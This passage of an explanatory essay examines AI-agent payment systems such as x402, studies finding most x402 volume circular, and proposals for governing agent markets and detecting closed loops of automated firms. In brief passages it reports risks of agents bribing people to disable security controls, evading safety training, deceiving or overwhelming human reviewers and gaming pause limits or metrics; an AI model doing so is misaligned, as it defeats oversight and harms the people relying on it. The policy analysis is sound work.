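Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that asks an agent to create its website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a web address and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated cost. The shop approves the plan and sets a spending limit, and Mastercard's system records the approval. The agent can then make the purchases itself, using a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit.

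| System | Does a person approve the purpose? | Does a person set the budget? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Not required | Not required | In use, with a public record of payments |
| AP2 | Yes, in a signed mandate | Yes, if the mandate has a limit | Emerging standard |
| ACP | Yes, during the conversation | Yes, by agreeing to the price | Emerging standard |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Yes, by approving a plan | Yes, with a spending limit | Launched in June 2026 |

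In September 2026, Hodge still described four payment protocols as emerging: AP2, ACP, x402 and MPP, a machine payment standard from Stripe and Tempo. He found that x402 was the most widely adopted. More than 30 companies, including Coinbase and Stripe, had joined Agent Pay for Machines when Mastercard (2026) launched it. By late October, Roberts (2026) had reported in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard's head of product saw the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse as a turning point.

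Users of x402 can add their own limits. For example, Amazon's cloud business now offers budget and time limits on agents' payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). The simplest limit is the amount of money in the wallet, but this stops working once the wallet receives income.

Even the stricter systems cover only part of a supply chain. In an example from Mastercard, a florist's single request becomes a series of purchases within one budget. Suppose the florist sets a limit of $200, and the agent pays $60 to an automated design firm, which then spends $10 on stock photographs. The florist approved the $60, but the $10 falls under the design firm's own budget. If the design firm's owner has forgotten about the firm, nobody approved the photograph purchase.

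A customer who buys bread from a human baker doesn't approve what the baker spends on flour either, but the baker is a person with purposes of their own. In a chain of automated firms, a person may approve a payment only once, at the florist's end, and a self-sustaining loop would have no one in the florist's position.

Long chains also make mistakes harder to undo. Card networks' dispute rules are built around a single clear order, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a faulty payment when agents pay other agents.

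### 136.7 million payments

Supporters of agent payments have pointed to x402's hundreds of millions of settlements as proof that a machine economy exists. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. It found another 49.5 million, worth $9.0 million, on the Solana blockchain, where the data are less precise.

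x402 payments are difficult to count because the blockchain does not record the 402 reply, which passes between two computers, so a payment looks like any other transfer with a signed authorisation. Ling and colleagues counted the transfers of this kind that came through one of 30 known facilitators. Counting every USDC transfer sent from any address that had ever relayed such an authorisation would have given a total of $42.3 billion, about 960 times as much.

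Ling and colleagues then grouped wallets that seemed to belong together. Wallets went into the same group if one unusual source had funded them, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Funding from exchanges and other services that fund many unrelated wallets didn't count as a link. The grouping let them divide the payments into three categories.

| Category | What the record shows | Share of payments | Value |
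|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | No link between payer and recipient | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. Four closed groups also passed around $779,489, none of which reached anyone outside them.

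The largest internal group had 337 wallets, each of which started with $40 or $50 from the same source. They made 31.6 million payments to one account, which took in $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the source. The other $6,917 didn't return, which is about $1 for every $60 the account took in. In the Flash Crash, fast traders similarly traded 135 contracts among themselves for every one they kept.

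Internal payments may be genuine, and a linked group may have more than one owner. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents might fund them all from one account and record real purchases as payments between them. Ling and colleagues compare this to the internal ledger of a payment company such as Stripe, whose entries nobody would count as separate sales. They also calculate that if every group flagged by only one kind of evidence were counted as genuine, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 72.4% of the total, compared with 85.0% in the main result.

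### How much of it was real trade?

Ling and colleagues could only put independent trade somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. That is between about $670 and $72,000 a day.

The upper figure counts as real every payment that couldn't be proven fictitious, including all the internal payments. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached services listed in the main public catalogue of x402 sellers. Real payments could total less than this, because a payer with no visible link to a seller might be the same seller using another address. The other $12.6 million of unattributed money went to recipients outside the catalogue, which may be private services or ordinary wallets.

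To narrow the range, the researchers had seven people judge the behaviour of 500 payers and trained statistical models on their judgements. The models classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. Ling and colleagues treat this only as an estimate, because the seven judges could easily have mistaken an honest bot for a dishonest one.

The catalogue listed 25,163 offers on Base, but they directed payments to just 811 recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Half of the 624 had earned less than $4 each. Two sellers had posted 77% of the offers and had earned about $2,234 between them.

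### When honest buyers are also bots

To find fake trading on stock and cryptocurrency exchanges, investigators look for accounts that trade day and night at regular intervals, long runs of identical amounts, and many accounts funded from the same source. They can also compare a suspicious trade with the market price.

These signals are much weaker for agent payments. Honest agents also work at night, and an honest customer of a service that charges $0.001 a request will pay exactly that amount thousands of times. A company that provides wallets for agents may legitimately fund them all from one account. Most x402 payments are plain transfers with no market price to compare them with.

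The remaining test, *value closure*, checks whether the money paid reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of accounts. Suppose a company puts $100 into each of ten wallets, and each wallet makes 10,000 one-cent payments to the same account, which receives $1,000 in total. If the account belongs to a weather service that spends the money on satellite data and salaries, the value has left the group. If the account sends the $1,000 back to the company, the loop is closed. The 100,000 payments look identical in both cases, which differ only in an ordinary transfer made afterwards.

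For groups that aren't completely closed, Ling and colleagues calculate an inflation factor:

$$\text{inflation factor} = \frac{\text{all payments by the group}}{\text{payments that end outside the group}}$$

A group's factor is the number of payments it made divided by the number that ended outside the group. The factor is 1 for a group that buys only from outsiders and infinite for a closed group. One large group made 29.5 million payments, of which 272,779 ended outside it, so its factor was about 108. Another group's factor was about 7,800.

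Value closure can still miss some circular payments. Ling and colleagues didn't trace money through exchanges, because an exchange mixes the funds of many unrelated customers. If an operator returned money to the group through an exchange, the trail might therefore appear to end outside the group.

The timing of payments gave some further evidence. Customers of the listed services tended to be much busier at some hours of the day than others. On a measure where zero means equally busy at all hours, their median score was 0.79, compared with 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category and 0.12 for those in linked groups. This is probably because people start the customers' tasks, so activity falls when those people are asleep. The difference isn't decisive, because some payers in the linked groups also had a daily rhythm, and an honest agent may run on a fixed schedule.

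### The price of 136.7 million payments

Anyone could have made the same number of payments for about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. The total is uncertain because fees on Base vary. Ling and colleagues give a range of $96,000 to $554,000, and a second estimate from a larger sample of receipts came to $142,996.

The facilitators paid these fees, mostly to encourage real use, so the payments cost the operators almost nothing. An operator needed some money to send in a circle but got nearly all of it back. Some operators also had a reason to do this, because public rankings list x402 services by number of payments and promoters of several cryptocurrency tokens cite the volume as a selling point.

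The subsidy probably matters a lot. Coinbase's facilitator handled nearly two-thirds of the settlements on Base. On 1 January 2026 it began charging for each one, and the daily total dropped by about 684,000. But some of the largest groups were also shutting down that month, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the charge caused.

Before that, volume had grown while the number of users shrank, although a growing market would normally gain customers. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By January, only 14,581 wallets were making payments, with an average of 832 each.

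The fee estimates also show that x402 hasn't fully solved tiny payments. For a purchase of a hundredth of a cent, the network fee would be 10 to 26 times the price. This is far better than a card, but somebody still has to cover the fee or combine many purchases into one settlement, as the voucher method does.

### How the other counts compare

Several other researchers measured x402 in 2026, using different periods and counting rules. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) has the narrowest count, which covers a single settlement contract on Base.

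| Source | What it covers | Total value | What remained after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 30 days in early 2026 | $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain | $1.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $187,861 to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | $639,049 | No check for linked accounts |
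| *Web3 x AI Agents* | One contract on Base, to 1 September 2026 | $130,171 | Less than half, after one day of circular transfers |

Excluding the most obvious circular payments reduces the total value by about half, whether one uses the filter Levine cites, Hodge's filter, or Ling and colleagues' fictitious category. Levine's low figure is more convincing because he works for a cryptocurrency investor and is optimistic about x402.

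But what's left isn't all real trade. Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. The group of 337 wallets would have passed all three checks.

Hodge also tried to estimate how many of the remaining buyers were AI agents, since a simple script leaves the same record as an agent. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million (roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million) looked to him like agents' spending. He assumed that an agent would pay varying amounts because it would explore different services. He admits that this misses agents that use one service repeatedly, and Ling and colleagues regard fixed prices as normal for honest agents, so his lower figure is probably too low.

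Jin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They counted 11.6 million settlements in 30 days, averaging about five and a half cents, and described this as an active market in small services. They checked that each payment took place, but not whether the payer and recipient were linked. Their count works out at about 388,000 payments a day. Ling and colleagues had found that one payer and one recipient began trading with each other on 9 June, raising the daily total by about 395,000 payments. If that pair was still trading in July, it could account for nearly everything Jin and colleagues counted.

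The numbers of buyers and sellers are also odd. The data show 84,314 recipients and only 16,892 payers, or about five sellers for every buyer. Sellers normally have more customers than that. The public catalogue had also listed only 811 recipients on Base in June.

Even the basic totals don't match. Chainalysis counted just over 138 million payments on Base up to September. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million up to 23 June, and adding the 11.6 million that Jin and colleagues found in the following weeks gives more than 148 million. The counts must have been based on different rules for what qualifies as an x402 payment.

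The purchases that researchers can identify are fairly ordinary. Chainalysis found that AI model use was the largest category. Hodge found that speculation on new tokens dominated in late 2025, followed by payments through a single contract in early 2026, then AI services again in the middle of the year. Levine describes sales teams whose agents buy an ordinary business input, the contact details of possible customers, for a few cents each.

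### A real loop would look much the same

Most x402 payments were between linked accounts, and in many cases an operator was apparently paying itself, so the volume is poor evidence of a machine economy. At the rate Ling and colleagues measured, all x402 payments on Base would total only about $57 million a year, or one dollar for every $870,000 of US private industries' gross output.

Payments that stay within a closed group can still reflect real production, however. Suppose the same investment fund gave Alexander's steel and robot companies their starting money. If they paid each other through x402, Ling and colleagues' method would probably put them in one group. No money would leave the group, so the payments would count as fictitious even though the companies were producing more steel and robots every period. Their payments would also be regular and continue through the night, like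 those of the wallets that paid themselves.

The two cases differ in what the payments bought. After a million rounds, the wallets have the same money they started with, but the steel company has a mine full of robots, which the blockchain doesn't record. In Critch's production web, regulators lose track of the firms because digital currencies leave them nothing to audit. With x402, researchers could trace all of the four closed groups' money and still not know whether anyone had delivered anything. Proof of delivery would help, and physical signs such as electricity use might be better evidence than any count of payments.

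The pattern of x402 payments today counts against a hidden loop of real firms. The payments mostly form separate stars, in which many wallets pay one central account and the central accounts hardly pay each other. Firms that supplied one another would leave a much more tangled pattern, because sellers would also be buyers. A robot maker, for example, would buy steel from a company that buys its robots. But this can't be a reliable test for long, because an operator with 337 wallets could easily program them to pay each other in a ring.

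### The case for decoupling, and against it

Some people want agents to have an economy of their own. Xu (February 2026) argues for this in a section of *The Agent Economy* entitled "The Case for Decoupling". Xu uses "decoupling" in a narrower sense, to mean making agents independent of banks, identity documents and courts. The aim is not to shrink people's share of the economy, although this independence could have that effect.

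Xu starts from the fact that an agent has no passport and can't open a bank account, so a person must always open one for it. With millions of agents making payments of a fraction of a cent, having people approve each payment would cost more than the purchases. A blockchain removes the need for a bank because anyone or anything that can generate a cryptographic key can hold money on it. It can also do some of the work of courts. If one agent hires another to do a calculation, the buyer can lock the payment in a *smart contract*, a program on the blockchain that releases the money when it receives proof of the result.

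Agents could then use their earnings to pay for their own computing power and electricity. Xu calls these arrangements "closed loops" and sees them as an advantage. Xu argues that as long as agents depend on human intermediaries, they remain tools and can't be economic equals.

Small payments are the strongest argument for giving agents their own money, and x402 shows that the technology works, but that doesn't mean agents need it. The coffee shop's owner has approved a plan and a limit once, so the agent can make a thousand purchases within them without asking each time.

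The replacement for courts is less convincing. A smart contract can check a mathematical proof, but it can't verify that a delivery drone left the right parcel at the right door. Xu accepts that this problem is unsolved. x402's payment methods don't hold money until delivery, so a cheated buyer has neither a court nor a smart contract to rely on.

Xu suggests that reputation could fill part of the gap, with agents pledging their good record instead of property. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry where agents can list themselves and receive ratings, on three blockchains. They found that only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid entry with a live service, and that 59% to 91% of reviewers appeared to be coordinated fakes. Faking a good reputation, or destroying someone else's, typically cost 0.3 to 5.5 cents. A better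 registry might produce more reliable ratings, but a lender would be unwise to accept these as security.

Removing people from payments also removes their chances to stop a bad one. Hodge notes that an x402 purchase leaves no room for a confirmation step or a review queue. Banks' usual alerts also help little, because each payment is too small to trigger a limit on value, while the number of payments would trigger almost any limit on frequency.

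Xu also worries about safety, because an agent with its own money could hire people to do things its safety training forbids, or bribe them to switch off security controls. Xu proposes limits on what agents may buy, outside approval for large payments, emergency pauses, and taxes on agents' profits to fund public services. Human sponsors would be liable for damage at first, and insurance and the agents' own deposits would cover it later. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the case for independence, because agents that people can limit, tax and halt still depend on people as rule-makers.

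x402 depends on a few companies run by people. Coinbase's facilitator handled 63.5% of the settlements in Ling and colleagues' study, and Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC. The American company Circle issues USDC and can freeze tokens held at a particular address. Coinbase and Circle could therefore disrupt a harmful loop of automated firms that used x402 today, provided they could tell which payments belonged to it. The futures exchange interrupted the hot-potato trading in 2010 in a similar way.

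## Virtual agent economies: a proposal for steering markets of AI agents

The market around x402 grew without anybody deciding what it should do for people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think people should design markets for AI agents deliberately. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. In computing, a sandbox is a closed-off space where a program can't damage anything outside, so the name describes what they hope to build more than what exists.

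### Designed or accidental, open or sealed

Sandbox economies differ in whether people built them on purpose or they grew on their own. They also differ in *permeability*, which is how much the agents' market and the human economy can affect each other. Real and imagined markets fit this scheme roughly as follows.

| | Permeable | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Agents trading employees' real belongings in an office | Vending-Bench Arena, with its simulated shoppers |
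| Accidental | x402 | Alexander's steel and robot companies, if they traded only with each other |

Tomašev and colleagues expect present trends to lead to a vast, accidental and highly permeable agent economy. A fully permeable one would just be AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. People could choose a less permeable one, but no company or government can make that choice alone. Suppose 100 companies agree to keep agents' money out of the banking system, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the agreement. If their decisions are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will let money through.

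Sealing a market off from the human economy isn't always good for people. A self-sustaining loop would be closed to human customers, but its mines and power plants would still use land and energy that people need. Ideally, people could place orders in the market, but its crashes wouldn't spread to the human economy.

### An auction for computing time

To keep such a market fair, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same budget. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for shared resources such as computing power, data or a place in a queue.

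Suppose a nurse, a student and an engineer share a computing centre that offers 30 hours of computing time by day and 60 by night. Each person's agent gets 100 credits to bid for hours. The nurse needs quick answers at work, and the engineer runs long simulations that can wait until night. The price of each type of hour is the total number of credits bid for it divided by the number of hours on offer.

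| | Credits bid for day | Credits bid for night | Day hours won | Night hours won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Student | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Engineer | 20 | 80 | 4 | 32 |

Together, the agents bid 150 credits for each type of hour, so a day hour costs 5 credits and a night hour 2.5. The result should pass Dworkin's *envy test*, which requires that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Any of the three agents could have bought either of the other bundles for 100 credits, so an agent that knew its user's wishes would have bought another bundle if the user preferred it.

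With unequal budgets, the nurse does much worse. If the engineer had 1,000 credits and divided them in the same proportions, the nurse would get about 7 day hours and 1.4 night hours.

Equal budgets would keep people in this market as customers even if wages disappeared. The nurse would still have 100 credits after losing a job, so sellers would still have a reason to serve the nurse. But credits can buy only what somebody has put into the shared pool. If an automated firm offered the computing centre dollars for the same hours, they would reach the pool only if the owner turned the money down or a government bought them for it.

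### When one agent is better than another

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it wins. If the engineer's agent did twice as much work in an hour as the others, its 36 hours would be worth 72 of theirs. The envy test wouldn't detect this, because it compares only the hours people receive, not what their agents can do with them.

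The closest real trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. In the version that counted, the agents struck 186 deals without asking their users to approve any. In two other versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, less powerful Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. At the average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person, a weaker agent would cost its user about $14, compared with a budget of $100.

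Participants hardly noticed the gap between the models. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model once preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers from one company who haggled over used goods, so the figures may not apply to an auction. But Anthropic assigned the models at random in those two versions, so the evidence that the model caused the gap is fairly convincing.

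A designer could reduce the gap by giving everyone the same model, or stop it from growing by making unspent credits expire. If agents could save their gains and one gained 5% a round on the others, it would have about 2.7 times their budget after twenty rounds.

Equal budgets also invite fraud. An engineer who registered nine imaginary people would have 1,000 credits, and the effect on the nurse would be the same as before. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for *proof of personhood*, evidence that each budget belongs to a different person. One existing system scans people's irises, and another relies on verified people to vouch for others. Someone who has no agent, or doesn't want one, would still need another way to take part.

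### Missions, credentials and overseers

Markets could also reward agents for working towards a goal people have chosen together, an arrangement Tomašev and colleagues call a *mission economy*. They suggest starting with small cases such as a university's electricity grid or a city's delivery vehicles. The university might pay agents to move electricity use away from the busiest hour. An agent could cheat by first raising its use at that hour so it had more to cut. Critics of mission policies also complain that officials pick winners and that progress on one goal can do harm elsewhere.

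Agents that work together on a task would share the credit for a result that a user values. If someone pays for a holiday plan, part of the payment would go to the agent that supplied the train times, and part of that to the agent that checked them. A loop of firms with no user at the end would earn nothing under this rule. But it could still earn ordinary money elsewhere, so the rule protects people only if agents can't easily leave the market.

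A *verifiable credential* is a signed digital certificate. A marketplace might issue one to confirm that a seller delivered its last thousand orders. A buyer can check that nobody has altered the credential, but still has to trust whoever issued it. The coordinated fake reviews in the ERC-8004 registry show that a record is of little use without a trustworthy issuer. Agents could also use cryptography to prove that they can afford something without revealing their whole budget. This doesn't help if an agent reveals its budget anyway, as one did in Project Deal by advertising that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle.

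Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. AI overseers watch the market and flag suspicious trades, automated judges freeze accounts while they collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. On Base, x402 users made about 488,000 payments a day in the period that Ling and colleagues studied. If the automated tiers referred one payment in 10,000 to the human experts, the experts would have about 49 cases a day to review, or about 49,000 in a market with a thousand times as many payments.

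| Mechanism | Human link it protects | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Customer | Owners sell outside the shared pool |
| Mission markets | Rule-maker | Agents exploit the way results are measured |
| Credentials | Customer and rule-maker | Issuers certify bad agents |
| Tiered oversight | Rule-maker | Human reviewers get too many cases |
| Training and stronger benefits | Worker and customer | Retraining fails or benefits are too small |

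None of these would make automated firms need people's savings, so breakaway could happen even in a well-run agent market. The protection for workers is probably the weakest, because Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite evidence that retraining has been of limited help to displaced workers.

### Taxing what doesn't reach people

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aligning AI with its operators isn't enough if the companies and markets around it pursue something else. They suggest, among other measures, a higher tax on *human-detached* activity, such as financial speculation in which one trader's gain is another's loss. They would also tax activity that harms people, such as selling addictive products.

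A tax could work very well against a closed loop. If a government took 10% of the steel from Alexander's two companies, their growth would fall by nearly half. People would own the steel the government collected, so part of the loop would be producing for them.

It is hard to decide what counts as detached. Suppose the steel company sells 20% of its output to carmakers and 80% to the robot maker, which uses all of it to replace worn-out mining robots. A tax inspector who looked only at direct sales would call 80% of the business detached, although the carmakers couldn't get their steel without those robots. The inspector would have to follow the whole supply chain, and even then couldn't be sure whether a company that reinvested everything meant to serve people later.

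A small tax on every trade between agents would be easier to collect. It might discourage pointless rapid trading, but it would fall more heavily on goods that pass through many firms. The steel and robot companies could avoid the tax on trades between them by merging.

Edelman and colleagues also propose *market intermediaries*, AI agents that buy services for large groups of people and pay suppliers according to how well the customers fare by their own standards. An intermediary might pay a tutoring company $10 a month for each student, plus up to $10 more if the student is learning what they wanted to learn. A company that kept students hooked without teaching them much would earn about half as much as one that taught them well.

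This would strengthen people's position as customers, but someone has to measure how they are doing, and a tutor could learn to produce flattering answers rather than help students learn. Edelman and colleagues list cheap measurement and resistance to manipulation among the unsolved problems. Intermediaries also have no influence over a firm that never sells to people.

### A name that a court can use

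Taxes, credentials and fines all require someone to know which agent did what, but AI agents have no system of legal identity comparable to those for people and companies. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. China's Qin dynasty made people take surnames partly so that it could tax them, and companies today must register before they can use the courts.

One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. This would protect people's role as owners and rule-makers, but it conflicts with a common legal principle that people aren't liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. For example, an owner who tells an agent to make $1 million may not know how it will try to do so.

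The other option is to make the agent itself a legal person that can own assets and lose them in court. If an agent with $50,000 caused $1 million of damage, its victims could recover only 5% of their losses. Legal personhood would also make it easier for an agent to operate without a human owner, as LoPucki feared.

Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and rules that confine agents to approved platforms. They ask how long a bad record should last, since one accidental breach of contract perhaps shouldn't bar an agent forever. They cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived traders can tamper with their records, which is a concern for AI agents because software can run indefinitely.

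### The leakage problem

Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial barriers between agent markets and the wider economy, because a market that could affect nothing outside would be safe but nearly useless. For example, agents could use a separate currency, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. If agents could exchange only 1% of their credits a day, a panic among them couldn't quickly drain the banks, but people who had counted on those credits would still lose out.

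Four of the same researchers returned to the problem three months later in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They call it the *leakage problem*, because every channel that makes an agent market valuable can also let harm out. They propose listing and monitoring every channel, and having people check agents' payments and messages before these affect the outside world. But they concede that agents might deceive or overwhelm the reviewers.

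"Virtual agent economies" proposes using many safeguards at once and starting with narrow uses. The safeguards include trading pauses like the one in the E-mini and deposits that agents lose if they misbehave. Some limits would be secret, because an agent that knew the limit for a pause might stay just below it. The proposal would also tie every agent to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create. That would be stricter than the spending mandates in AP2, which show who approved a purchase but not who owns every firm further along the chain.

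This makes the proposal more realistic but doesn't show that it works. The added controls also need a powerful central authority, and the researchers warn that people or AI systems could capture it.

### What governments and companies tried in 2026

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million from several funders for work that includes testing these ideas in virtual marketplaces. The call for proposals, Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, lists both the DeepMind proposal and Hadfield and Koh's survey among the work it builds on.

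Singapore had already run a government sandbox with Google, but it tested individual agents on jobs such as checking websites and helping people apply for benefits, not on trading. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that today's identity and permission systems, designed largely for human users, may have to change.

Governments have moved fastest on identity. China introduced its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which includes digital ID cards (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). A shared standard makes it easier to trace agents but also easier for them to trade, so the market might grow faster than the safeguards.

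Estonia's government has drafted a plan for an "agent code" linked to a person in a shared register. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), critics fear security risks and doubt that the plan will meet its goals. The government has narrowed the first stage to one agent per individual, which would suit an equal-budget auction quite well. But this stage leaves out companies, and therefore automated firms.

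US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty for agents to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. An industry body with 40 members governs the standard that agents use to spend money, and International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that the federal government had issued no rules of its own. British regulators told ministers in November that existing law applies to personal AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*.

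### The country next door

Competition between countries, which Critch described in version 1c of his story, could weaken all these rules. Suppose safety checks add 4% to an automated firm's costs in one country and nothing in its neighbour. Buyers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper firm. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, and they call for international standards that leave no safe havens. Edelman and colleagues worry that countries with slow, human regulators will fall behind. They suggest training AI representatives on citizens' values, so that the representatives could negotiate rules at machine speed. Voters would have to trust these representatives to decide questions that the voters had never been asked about.

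A large country can more simply apply its rules to every agent that sells to its residents, wherever the agent's firm is based. Tomašev and colleagues mention laws that would forbid dealings with unregistered agents. A firm that wants 300 million customers will probably register, even if that costs 4%. But a firm that sells only to other automated firms has no such customers to lose. To enforce its rules on that firm, a government would have to rely on its control over assets the firm can't easily move abroad, such as mines and power plants.

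## Signs that a closed loop is forming

Governments have to notice a loop of automated firms before they can tax or stop it. Each case described so far lacks some human links but keeps others, and comparing the cases narrows down what to look for.

| Case | Human links removed | Could it feed itself? | What stopped it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and iron, steel and robots | Workers, customers, savers | Yes, on paper | A missing input, or owners who stop investing |
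| Production web | Workers, then rule-makers, finally customers | Yes, because the story assumes machines that can build almost anything | Owners whose AI obeys them, or governments that act early |
| Automation breakaway | Savers | It could pay for itself but might still need workers and customers | Falling sales, or taxes on machine income |
| Fly book | Customers, as far as anyone knows | No, it produced nothing | Somebody changed the price |
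| Flash Crash | Outside buyers, for a few seconds | No, the traders produced nothing and paid fees | A five-second pause |
| AI-run shops | None, though AI did much of the managing | No | Too few customers, and mistakes that people had to correct |
| Ownerless companies | Owners | Only if the business is profitable | Courts, taxes, or founders who want the profits |
| x402 payments | Human approval of each purchase | Nothing suggests so | Network fees, or a freeze by Coinbase or Circle |
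| Designed agent markets | None, if the safeguards hold | Only if agents can trade outside the market | Trading pauses, taxes, limits on exchange |

Loops that could sustain themselves exist only in theory, and the real loops between programs produced nothing. Convincing evidence would therefore have to show people dropping out of the trade while the firms still produce more than they consume.

### Workers: pay and physical work

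In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different definition and also reports a record low.

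Both figures may simply mean that profits are growing faster than pay. If national income rises from 100 to 106 while the labour share slips from 50% to 49.6%, workers still earn about 5% more. The decline also began before today's AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

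Chen tested whether AI affected pay in 22 occupational groups. For each additional unit on a scale of exposure to AI, pay grew 6.5 percentage points less between 2019 and 2023. But it had already grown 3.9 points less per unit between 2015 and 2019, and the remaining 2.7 points could be due to chance.

A recession would be a better test. Profits usually fall before pay does, so the labour share tends to rise in a slump. If the labour share kept falling during a recession, and inflation-adjusted total pay fell too, a profit boom could not explain the decline.

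The amount an economy spends on pay doesn't show whether it could run without people, so someone would also have to examine the physical work. In advanced chip plants, overhead vehicles already carry silicon wafers between machines, but people build the plant, install the machines, replace worn parts and work out why a batch has failed. Most large power transformers are built to order, and much of the winding and insulating is still done by hand. Robot makers use robots to machine and weld parts, but people often thread the cables through the joints. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run factories where robots assemble robots, sometimes for weeks with nobody on the floor, but people still bring in parts and repair what breaks.

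One could measure progress toward a closed loop by how long each plant in a supply chain would keep working without people on site. Suppose a mine could run for 90 days, a chip plant for ten and a transformer factory for two. After two days, the chain would depend on its stock of transformers, however long the mine could run. A long unattended run at one plant is ordinary automation, since a hydroelectric dam can run for weeks with hardly anyone there. It would be a stronger sign if every plant in the chain could run long enough for the others to build and fit its replacement parts.

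### Customers: how far output is from a person

Household consumption was 67.6% of US GDP in the third quarter, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). It was less than half in 1944 because of government spending on the war, and recovered afterwards. An investment boom also lowers the share. *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* (Ma, 2026) reports that spending on data centres and other information-processing hardware now exceeds investment in housing. But people use the data centres too, so this comparison doesn't show that firms have stopped serving people.

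The US figure could also miss a loop if its data centres are in the US and its factories are abroad. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) points out that imports offset much of the AI investment surge in GDP. Suppose GDP is 100 and households consume 68. If firms buy an extra 5 of imported servers, investment rises by 5 and net exports fall by 5, so GDP stays at 100 and the consumption share at 68%. If firms had bought the same servers from American factories with spare capacity, GDP would be 105 and the share would fall to 64.8%.

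It would be more informative to follow sales until they reach a person. Suppose the steel company sells a fraction $f$ of each batch to carmakers, who sell to households, and the rest becomes mining robots that produce the next batch. After $n$ rounds, the share of the original batch's value that has reached people is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 20%, half the value reaches people within about three rounds and 89% within ten. With $f$ at 2%, only 18% reaches them within ten rounds, and reaching half takes about 34.

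In an ordinary boom, this delay should shorten again once the new plants open and start supplying shops, hospitals or carmakers. If their output mostly goes into building more plants, and the delay grows year after year, a boom is a poor explanation. But patient owners might also keep the delay long on purpose, as the turnpike theorems suggest, so even this measure would take years to show whether a closed loop is forming.

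The amount AI firms earn from each other would be a useful first figure, but no official series reports it separately. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that AI is spread across broader categories such as semiconductors, software and IT services, and that it is often impossible to identify the services that use it. Many countries could measure these sales better with tax records. Belgium, for example, requires companies to list their business customers for value-added tax, so its government already knows a good deal about who sells to whom.

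### Savers: whose money builds the data centres

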